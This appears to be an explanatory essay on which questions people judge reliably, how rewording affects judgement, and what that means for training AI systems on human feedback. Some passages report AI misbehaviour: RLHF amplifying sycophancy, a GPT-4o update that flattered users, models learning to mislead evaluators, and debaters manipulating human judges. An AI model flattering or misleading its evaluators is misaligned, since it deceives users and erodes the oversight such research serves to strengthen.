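# Which questions people judge well or badly, and whether rewording them helps

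## What it means to judge a question well

People judge some kinds of question reliably and others badly, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Behavioural scientists have documented both effects for decades, mostly through surveys and laboratory experiments. These effects now matter in practice for artificial intelligence because developers train and check AI systems using human feedback (judgements by people, such as ratings, comparisons or labels). If most people get a certain type of question wrong in the same direction, a system that learns from their answers will probably get it wrong too. It is therefore useful to find out which questions people get wrong in this way, and whether rewording them helps.

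### How human judgements train an AI system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, known as RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first train the model on example answers written by people. Annotators then look at a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from those picks to score any answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

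Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers. The question was who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the answer with Ramaphosa, who was president. But the dataset records only which answer the annotator chose, and they may have known who was president or may simply have found the longer, more careful reply more trustworthy.

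The reward model usually turns such picks into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that annotators prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If annotators pick A over B 60 times in 100, the gap between the two scores is about 0.4. The gap is the same whether they picked A because it was true or because it was flattering.

This matters because training can amplify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is mistaken. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β stands for how hard the developers push for high scores. As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees in 20 percent of its answers and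 corrects the user in the rest. If annotators prefer the agreeing answers 60 to 40, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5. The model then agrees 27 percent of the time at β = 1, about 65 percent at β = 5, and about 94 percent at β = 10. Real training is messier because scores vary from answer to answer. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common.

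Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Its trials with a small number of users had looked fine because those users liked the model. There is no reason to think they misjudged whether they liked it, but OpenAI needed them to answer a different question.

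When a program can check the answer, as with much code and some mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly instead of relying on people's judgments. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human preferences, and nobody has a program that can check the answers in those areas.

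### The question Irving and Askell asked

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, listed open problems for researchers outside computer science, including "What questions are people better at answering?" They suggested that if people turn out to be bad at some type of question, designers could "switch to reliable formulations", such as stating probabilities as frequencies. Where no reliable formulation exists, they wanted the trained system to detect its limits and express uncertainty. They gave these ideas only a few sentences and offered them as a research programme, not as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up the wider problem of systematic human error in a research agenda (AISI's *Cognitive Science*) that credits their paper.

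Irving and Askell gave four reasons why a direct question may get a wrong answer, and rewording looks more promising against some of them than others.

The most obvious reason people judge a question badly is bias. They answer quickly, rely on rules of thumb, and favour their own group. Better wording could plausibly help here, since they already have what they need to answer well and the old wording may have set off the wrong habit of thought.

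People may also lack the knowledge to judge a question well. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law, and a lay judge (someone without specialist training in the subject) will know little of either. Rewording the question won't give them that knowledge, although a new question might be about something they can check.

Limited capacity can also make people judge a question badly, however clear the question is. Choosing the best move in chess or designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do in the time available. If anything helps, it is probably decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones and combining the answers by a rule.

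Their last reason is that the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Perhaps in one community the right thing is to return at least half. Irving and Askell note that a researcher could find this out by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Both questions are easy to answer and they differ by only a couple of words, but the second is about behaviour, which may well fall short of the community's norms.

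To call an answer wrong, we need some idea of what the right answer would be. Irving and Askell propose the answer people would give if they had their biases pointed out, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It works well enough as a definition, but nobody can look up the answer it defines, and Irving and Askell doubt that human minds contain a coherent rational core.

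### Questions of fact, questions of value, and mixtures

A factual question, such as whether a program passes its tests, has an answer that does not depend on what anyone wants. A value question asks what is good or what somebody ought to do, such as whether a hospital should give its one available kidney to the younger of two patients. Much of what annotators judge involves both. Irving and Askell observe that asking which statement is "better" covers both kinds of question, since "better" statements might include "rain falls from clouds" as well as "rain is good for plants". The comparison about the South African president also combines a question of fact (who holds the office) with one about how much caution a good answer should show.

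A question is contested if people disagree about it along lines of group, belief or value, whether or not it has a known answer. Supporters of rival parties can disagree about last year's unemployment rate, even though it is in the official statistics. Conversely, nearly everyone can agree that torturing animals for fun is wrong, although this can't be confirmed with statistics.

### Accuracy and calibration

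Accuracy is the share of judgements that match an answer established independently. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured it for people checking a model's answers about long passages of text. For each question, evaluators had three minutes to say which of two options was right. The independent answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so they were also human judgements, but made more slowly and by several people. When the model had not yet been trained with RLHF, the evaluators were wrong in 41 to 43 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. After RLHF, they were wrong in 48 to 59 percent. They also approved of the model's answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points, although the answers had hardly become more correct.

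The finding about training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic. In their corrected version of the one experiment they repeated, the model's accuracy rose above 70 percent and the misleading pattern disappeared. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Because their objection is to the training, it bears less on the result from before RLHF, when capable adults with three minutes and a long text did only a little better than chance.

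Judges are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person says "75 percent sure" a hundred times, about 75 of those answers are correct. AISI lists as an open problem whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to unsure answers and to badly calibrated raters. Weighting answers this way depends on honest reports of confidence, which are not easy to get. Wen and colleagues let their evaluators choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, but set the payments to discourage them from choosing 50. They warn that their confidence figures are therefore not true probabilities.

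### Agreement

For many questions nobody has an independent answer, so researchers use agreement instead, which is how often different judges give the same answer. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that if two people following the same guidelines reach different conclusions, at least one of their labels is wrong. Agreement is therefore necessary for correct labels, but it is not sufficient, because both people can make the same mistake.

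Counting matches is also a poor way to measure agreement. Artstein describes a text with 19,000 words or symbols, of which about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 items, with none in common, they would still agree on 98 percent of the text.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

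α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the judges agree no more than they would by chance. For two judges who answer yes or no to every item, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of answers (two per item), d the number of items on which the judges differ, n₀ the number of noes and n₁ the number of yeses.

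Suppose two judges rate 100 items and agree on 90. They give 200 answers in all and disagree on 10 items, so d is 10. If each judge says yes to half the items, there are 100 yeses and 100 noes, and alpha is 1 − (199 × 10) ÷ (100 × 100), or about 0.80. If each judge says yes to only five items, and never to the same ones, there are 10 yeses and 190 noes, and alpha is 1 − (199 × 10) ÷ (190 × 10), or about −0.05.

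| | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to half the items | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Yes to five items each, none shared | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

The judges in the lower row agree slightly less often than chance would predict, even though they give the same answer on nine items out of ten. Computational linguists mostly treat values above 0.8 as reliable. Artstein finds this convention reasonable as long as no one relies on a single figure for a whole task.

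An overall agreement score can hide the fact that people judge some types of item badly. Four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their overall agreement (alpha) was 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on replies where the character tried to answer the question, but only 0.097, which is close to guessing, on replies where it dodged the question. The same people, using the same scale in the same session, could judge one type of reply but not the other.

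### Noise and systematic error

Noise is scatter in judgements that averaging over many judges reduces. Systematic error is error that the judges share, and averaging does not remove it. For N independent judges,

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (scatter)² ÷ N

Suppose that an answer deserves a score of 70, but judges' scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 20. One judge will typically miss by about 22 points. The average of a hundred judges will miss by about 10, and so will the average of ten thousand. With yes-or-no votes, adding judges can make the result less accurate. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote turns weakly good judgement into strong judgement and makes weakly bad judgement worse. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each judge is right 60 percent of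 the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

Inconsistent annotators add noise to ratings, and they can also shift the average. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator in PRISM who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. These results show that the effects of inconsistency don't average out, but not that the consistent annotators were right.

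Raters may share other errors too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions drift in the same direction, which agreement checks would miss. They have no measurements yet, but their hypothesis shows how raters could agree closely and still be wrong.

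### Three kinds of rewording and three tests

An equivalent rewording gives the same information and has the same correct answer as the original. For example, "The train is late on 3 days in 10. Would you rely on it to get to work?" can be reworded as "The train is on time on 7 days in 10. Would you rely on it to get to work?" A framing effect occurs when people answer the two versions differently.

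A clarifying rewording settles what an ambiguous question meant. For example, "Is this recipe quick?" could become "Can one person get this from the shopping bag to the table in thirty minutes?", which makes clear that the chopping counts. Misunderstandings of this sort can lead a judge to the wrong answer. Irving and Askell ran an informal trial in which two experts argued over a problem in theoretical computer science, one of them lying on purpose. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar.

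A substitute question is an easier question asked in place of the original, and it may have a different answer. For example, someone might replace "Will this bridge carry a twenty-tonne lorry?" with "Does this bridge look well kept?"

It is not always clear whether two prompts are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that they classed as equivalent, and 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In their most striking case, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are alarming, but a person without training in nuclear engineering might read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless management, so part of the gap could be a difference in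 meaning.

Telling a clarification from a substitute can be just as hard. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Replacing "helpful" with "informative" clarifies the question if the developer meant informative all along, but substitutes a different question if the developer wanted all three. The new wording is the same in both cases, so one has to know what the original question was for.

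A rewording can improve on a question in three ways: more accurate answers, more agreement between judges, and faithfulness to the original, meaning that an answer to the new question also answers the old one. Agreement is the easiest to measure and the easiest to raise for bad reasons. For example, replacing "Is this argument sound?" with "Is this argument longer than 500 words?" would raise alpha, a measure of agreement, to 1, but the answers would no longer show whether the argument is sound.

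To measure whether rewording a question improves accuracy, one has to score the new answers against the *original* question. Suppose people can tell a well-kept bridge from a neglected one 95 percent of the time, and upkeep matches strength for 70 percent of bridges. Judging strength by looks then gives the right answer about 68 percent of the time. If people asked directly about strength are right only 60 percent of the time, the substitute question is still more accurate, and it might be a sensible choice for a one-off inspection. It is a much worse choice as a training signal, because training pushes a system towards whatever earns approval. Once builders are paid for bridges that look well kept, upkeep will match strength less than 70 percent of the time.

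Judgments on a value question usually can't be tested for accuracy, because there is no independent answer to compare them with. The remaining tests are agreement, which can be measured as a number, and faithfulness, which requires an argument.

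## Theories of why some subjects are harder to judge

Many of the questions that AI developers ask annotators have no independent answer to check against, so it would help to predict which ones people will judge badly. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, mostly in professionals. They wanted to know why some develop excellent judgement while others with just as much experience do not.

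### Tasks that suit experts

By the early 1990s, decision researchers had concluded that experts make serious errors because they rely on rules of thumb, while cognitive scientists had concluded that experts are competent and differ from novices in almost every aspect of their thinking. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour, and cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same. He thought both groups had paid too little attention to the tasks the experts performed.

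Shanteau found good evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Their tasks differ in roughly these ways:

| Where experts do well | Where experts do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
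| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The same task comes up repeatedly | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
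| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The same person can be good at one task and bad at another, so it makes little sense to call a judge reliable without saying on which questions. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard data such as the money customers owe, but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

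Some of these features probably matter much less than others. For example, fires and weather change constantly, yet fire commanders and weather forecasters are standard examples of skilled judgement. Features in the same column also tend to occur together, so a list can't show which of them affect how well people judge.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment was the case of a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician's predictions were always right because he felt patients' tongues before making them, and his unwashed hands spread the disease.

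Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more precise by separating the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. Their main example is a manager who uses a test to decide whom to hire. If new applicants resemble earlier ones, the manager's experience is a good guide, even if the test predicts performance only roughly. But a manager who never hires low scorers never finds out how well they would have done, and one who gives high scorers the best mentors may wrongly take their success as proof that the test works. Either manager can go on for years without discovering the mistake, because more hires of the same kind only add to the misleading evidence.

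Environments can be more or less kind, and a kind one does not guarantee accurate predictions. Hogarth and his co-authors point out that people may predict worse in a kind environment with a lot of random error than in a wicked one. The mismatch between the two settings is random in a kind environment and systematic in a wicked one, which is close to the distinction between noise and systematic error.

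Judging answers from an AI system may be a wicked task in this sense. AISI observes that non-experts can judge how trustworthy experts are from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models. People learned these cues from human speakers, and an AI system that has learned to win approval may sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The cues would then mislead nearly everyone in the same direction.

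### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions work. They spent several years trying to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

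Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how they knew, but interviewers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A trader who predicts the price of a stock has no such cues to learn, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

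People often have intuitions about questions they have no skill in judging. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at four. When asked to guess her university grades, most people immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading. Early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average. People have answered the question of how impressive her reading was instead of the one they were asked, usually without noticing.

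People can't easily tell whether an intuition comes from a crude rule of thumb or from years of practice, because the two feel much the same. Kahneman and Klein think confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, and flimsy evidence can fit together very well. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. When weather forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. Forecasters make these predictions repeatedly and learn within a day whether they were right.

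### What this predicts for lay judges

Most of these studies concern experts, so applying them to lay judges takes some extrapolation.

People should be good at judging everyday facts they have had many chances to check, such as whether a friend sounds tired on the phone or whether an animal is a dog or a cat. But many facts that feel familiar offer few such chances. People can't observe a country's crime rate in daily life, and they seldom find out when they guess wrong. Researchers have used surveys on politically contested facts to examine how far partisan loyalty shapes answers to such questions.

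Technical claims are different because their subject may be highly regular. Whether a bridge will hold or a program will crash has a definite answer, and engineers get plenty of feedback. Lay judges haven't had that feedback, so they should do badly on questions that experts do well on. According to *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, the gap between experts and novices should be widest on problems with a moderate amount of structure. A novice can solve a fully structured problem by following the steps, and even an expert doesn't know how to proceed when a problem has hardly any structure. If that is right, adding structure to a technical question might help a lay judge more than an expert.

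A study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe fits this suggestion. Physicians saw a photograph of a skin condition, a written list of the features visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Doctors in training made better diagnoses if they read the list first, presumably because it pointed them to features they would have missed. The more expert family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone. A rewording that helps one group of raters could therefore harm another.

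Expertise is unlikely to improve long-range forecasts much. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic predictions, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. To illustrate why, they ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could say how. Experts and lay judges alike should therefore be poor at such forecasts.

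Moral questions fit the theories worst. Kahneman and Klein define a regular environment by stable links between cues and later events, but no later event shows whether it was right to give a kidney to the younger of two patients. People do get feedback on their moral views through the approval and disapproval of those around them. This could make them good at predicting what their community will accept, which may differ from what is right. The theories therefore probably make no prediction about moral judgement, rather than predicting that it is poor.

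### Where the predictions are vague

None of the theories specifies how regular an environment must be or how much feedback is enough. This creates a risk of circular reasoning, because if experts' failure is the only evidence that a subject is unpredictable, unpredictability doesn't explain the failure. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that the result of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he started, and they infer from the experts' consistent failure that the environment is to blame.

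Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring predictability separately. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart did this for temperature and precipitation forecasts in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997). Accuracy closely tracked how predictable the task was, and it differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. That is good evidence for the general idea, although the study covered only two tasks, both in a field with excellent records. Nobody has comparable records for whether an AI system's answer was "helpful" or "harmful". The theories can't predict how much judgement varies between such concepts, but experiments on the instructions given to labellers measure it.

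The emphasis on personal feedback is also too narrow. As Larrick and Feiler note, most people avoid poisonous mushrooms without having tried any, because earlier generations passed the knowledge on. So laypeople can be right about many things they have never tested. They can also inherit mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries, and everyone who learned from the same source will share them.

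### When more judges help and when they don't

If single judges are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for this in 1785. His argument is a jury theorem, a result about the ability of groups to reach correct decisions (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021, *Jury Theorems*). It assumes a choice between two options, a majority vote, and judges who vote independently and are each right with the same probability.

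With three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. For eleven judges one adds up the chances that six, seven and so on up to eleven are right:

P(majority right) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where p is the chance that one judge is right and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right about 25 percent of the time, so a single judge would have done better.

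These figures hold only if the judges make their errors independently. If all eleven copy the same newspaper, the majority is right as often as the newspaper. In a less extreme and more relevant case, each judge is right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, which mislead most people. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall.

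| Number of judges | Majority right if every question is at 60% | Majority right on the mixed set | Majority right on the misleading quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 8% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | almost 0% |

Adding judges improves overall accuracy, but never past 75 percent, because the majority becomes more reliably wrong on the misleading questions. The level of agreement wouldn't reveal which questions are misleading, because about 70 percent of judges agree on the wrong answer to them, the same share that agrees on the right answer to ordinary questions.

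In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that assuming voters are independent is in basic tension with assuming they are competent. The mixed example suggests why. The judges' votes are independent only if we look at each question separately, but then it is no longer safe to assume that judges are better than chance on every question. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

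Dietrich and Spiekermann emphasise that jury theorems also assume that one of the options is objectively correct. A majority vote on a value question may still be fair, but the theorems give no reason to think it is correct unless value questions have correct answers.

### A method that expects some answers to be wrong

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, returned to the problem of shared errors six years later in connection with debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and a human judges who is right. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a function:

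H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The distributions account for people not always giving the same answer to a question. For example, if someone asks whether a program is safe, H might return "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3.

Irving imagines an ideal procedure that would ask people many small questions and combine the answers. Running it in full would take too much work, so debate lets people skip most of the steps. Repeating a question often enough can overcome random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about it, they have to be asked different questions.

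Nobody knows in advance which questions people judge wrongly, so Irving proposes to assume only that there aren't too many of them. Formally, the human judge H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. If ε is 0.01, people are wrong on at most one question in a hundred, but any question could be among those they get wrong.

He then changes the rules of the debate to allow for this. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions, and may replace people's answers to those questions with whatever he likes. If people are wrong on no more than that fraction, Bob can replace exactly the wrong answers, so Alice can't win by exploiting them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that still works when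 a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

The drawback is that Alice may lose some debates in which she is right. If her case depends on a single human judgement, Bob can overrule that judgement even though it is correct. She is safer with several arguments that rest on different kinds of question, since Bob may not be able to cover them all.

How often people judge correctly depends on the distribution μ, which could describe the questions they normally face or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them. People might be right about 99 percent of ordinary questions, while the debaters ask strange ones that almost all fall in the other 1 percent. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but Irving acknowledges that the error rate on them is still an assumption.

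In practice, a rule that covers every possible question is also too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to reject each answer and is reset every time, so he can't adapt his decisions to the course of the argument. The organisers test him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have thought out a great deal beforehand, and Irving isn't sure how to fix this.

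Wei Dai, in a comment on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many of the relevant questions have no true answers to compare with people's. Dai also worried that Bob might have too much power. He imagined replacing the human judge with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running. In a debate about one program, Bob could overrule every relevant answer, because these would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice would then struggle to establish anything she couldn't prove. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was.

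Irving replied that developers have roughly two options for ε. In some cases, they could spend more to get more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with more time, and compare these with the ordinary answers. This would give them some idea of ε if they also knew μ, which he admitted is hard. Otherwise, they could increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing" because it sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

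The comparison with better-resourced teams seems the stronger answer, but it detects only errors that the teams don't share. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that it would work well for technical claims, where experts have learned from feedback. It would help little with long-range forecasts, where a team of specialists may be as wrong as anyone else. For moral questions, it is unclear what would make the team's answer right.

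In the same discussion, Roger Dearnaley objected instead that a single error rate was too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated. Unlike tiredness, which may produce mostly random errors, manipulation produces errors in a direction that the manipulator has chosen. In a debate, the debating systems also choose which questions people see, so ε could rise as they become more skilful.

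### Matching the remedy to the error

Averaging treats noise. To treat systematic error, one has to change the question, give the judge better information or find a different judge.

A study of 29 clinicians illustrates how much noise alone can reduce accuracy. As Kahneman and Klein recount, Lewis Goldberg asked the clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the eleven scales of a personality test. He then calculated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, and used those weights to diagnose new cases. These simple models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The only plausible explanation is that the clinicians weighted the scales inconsistently from case to case. However, if a clinician generally gave too much weight to one scale, the model would have repeated that mistake.

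AISI's research agenda on systematic human error proposes remedies of both kinds. Pooling several raters' answers mainly reduces noise, but it can also cancel errors that are common in one group and rare in another. Giving confident raters more weight is likely to help when they are more accurate, but on misleading questions it could favour the people who are most sure of the wrong answer. Letting raters question the AI system gives them new information, and giving them an assistant built from weaker AI systems partly changes who is judging. Discussion between raters could go either way, depending on whether someone in the group knows something the others don't.

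*Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of many learning studies by Karelaia and Hogarth, found that the most effective feedback is information about the task itself, not about who was right. Hogarth and Soyer tried something similar in 2011, letting people watch a random process produce one outcome after another before estimating its probabilities. The participants then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people typically get wrong.

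A formula can sometimes replace a human judge. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical rules beat human judges in 63, roughly equalled them in 65 and did worse in 8. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and many similar cases. AISI assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it straight away. When people disagree about what counts as a good output, it isn't clear what a formula should predict.

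Changing the question can turn an impossible task into a feasible one. Larrick and Feiler give the example of financial analysts, who can estimate what a company's stock is worth fairly well using a simple rule based on its earnings and the market's usual price-to-earnings ratio. Predicting whether the price will rise is close to impossible, because the market has already taken the available information into account. Analysts who switch from predicting price changes to estimating value will therefore give much better answers, but a client who wants to know whether the price will rise still won't know.

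## Experiments that reword reasoning problems with known answers

Irving and Askell suggested switching to more reliable formulations, for example by stating probabilities as frequencies. Psychologists have tested this idea since the mid-1990s with puzzles that give every number needed to solve them. Rewording a puzzle does not change its correct answer, so researchers can easily see whether the new wording makes people more accurate.

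### The mammography problem

In the best-known of these puzzles, 1 percent of 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80 percent of the women who have cancer, but also for 9.6 percent of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

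P(cancer if positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

So a woman who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, recount that 95 out of 100 physicians put this chance between 70 and 80 percent. The physicians had probably confused it with the chance that a woman who has cancer tests positive.

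The same problem can be stated in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive result. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also get a positive result. How many of the women with a positive result have cancer? Ayal and Beyth-Marom set out the full counts in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
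|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The answer is 8 out of 103, which is again about 8 percent.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies, because someone would get them by counting cases in a sample of women. The percentages don't reflect how rare cancer is, since the 80 percent refers only to women with cancer and the 9.6 percent only to women without it. To combine them, the reader has to multiply each by the size of its group. In the count version, the 8 is already small because only 10 women had cancer, so the reader only has to add 8 and 95 and compare the 8 with the total. Writing "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000" would not help in the same way, because groups of 100 and 1,000 don't reflect how many women have cancer and how many don't.

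The two versions are equivalent, but the writer of the second did part of the calculation for the reader by working out that 9.6 percent of 990 is about 95. This is fine when the writer knows all the numbers, but the method can't be used on a question for which nobody has them.

### How much counts help

Experienced physicians did much better with counts on a similar problem about a screening test for colon cancer. According to Hoffrage and colleagues, only 1 of the 24 physicians who read the problem in probabilities came close to the correct answer of about 5 percent. That group's answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent. Of another 24 physicians who read it in counts, 16 got it right.

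Most people improve less than that. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, described a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments comparing the two forms. The completed analysis covered 35 articles and 226 performance estimates, according to Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), in *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. On average, 4 percent of people solved the problems when they were stated in probabilities, and 24 percent did when they were stated in counts.

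Rewording also helps with harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 64 advanced medical students in Berlin four diagnostic problems each, two stated in probabilities and two in counts. The problems had complications such as an unclear test result, two possible diseases or several tests in a row. The students solved 7 percent of the problems in probabilities and 45 percent of those in counts. The problem with an unclear test result showed the largest gain, from 1 percent correct in probabilities to 59 percent in counts.

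In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015) tested 259 business students and 181 executives on problems such as tracing a defective part to one of two suppliers. Suppose supplier A delivers 300 of every 1,000 parts, of which 45 are defective, and supplier B delivers the other 700, of which 70 are defective. Then 45 of the 115 defective parts, or about 39 percent, come from supplier A. Participants answered 19.7 percent of the problems correctly when the problems used percentages and 38.8 percent when they used counts.

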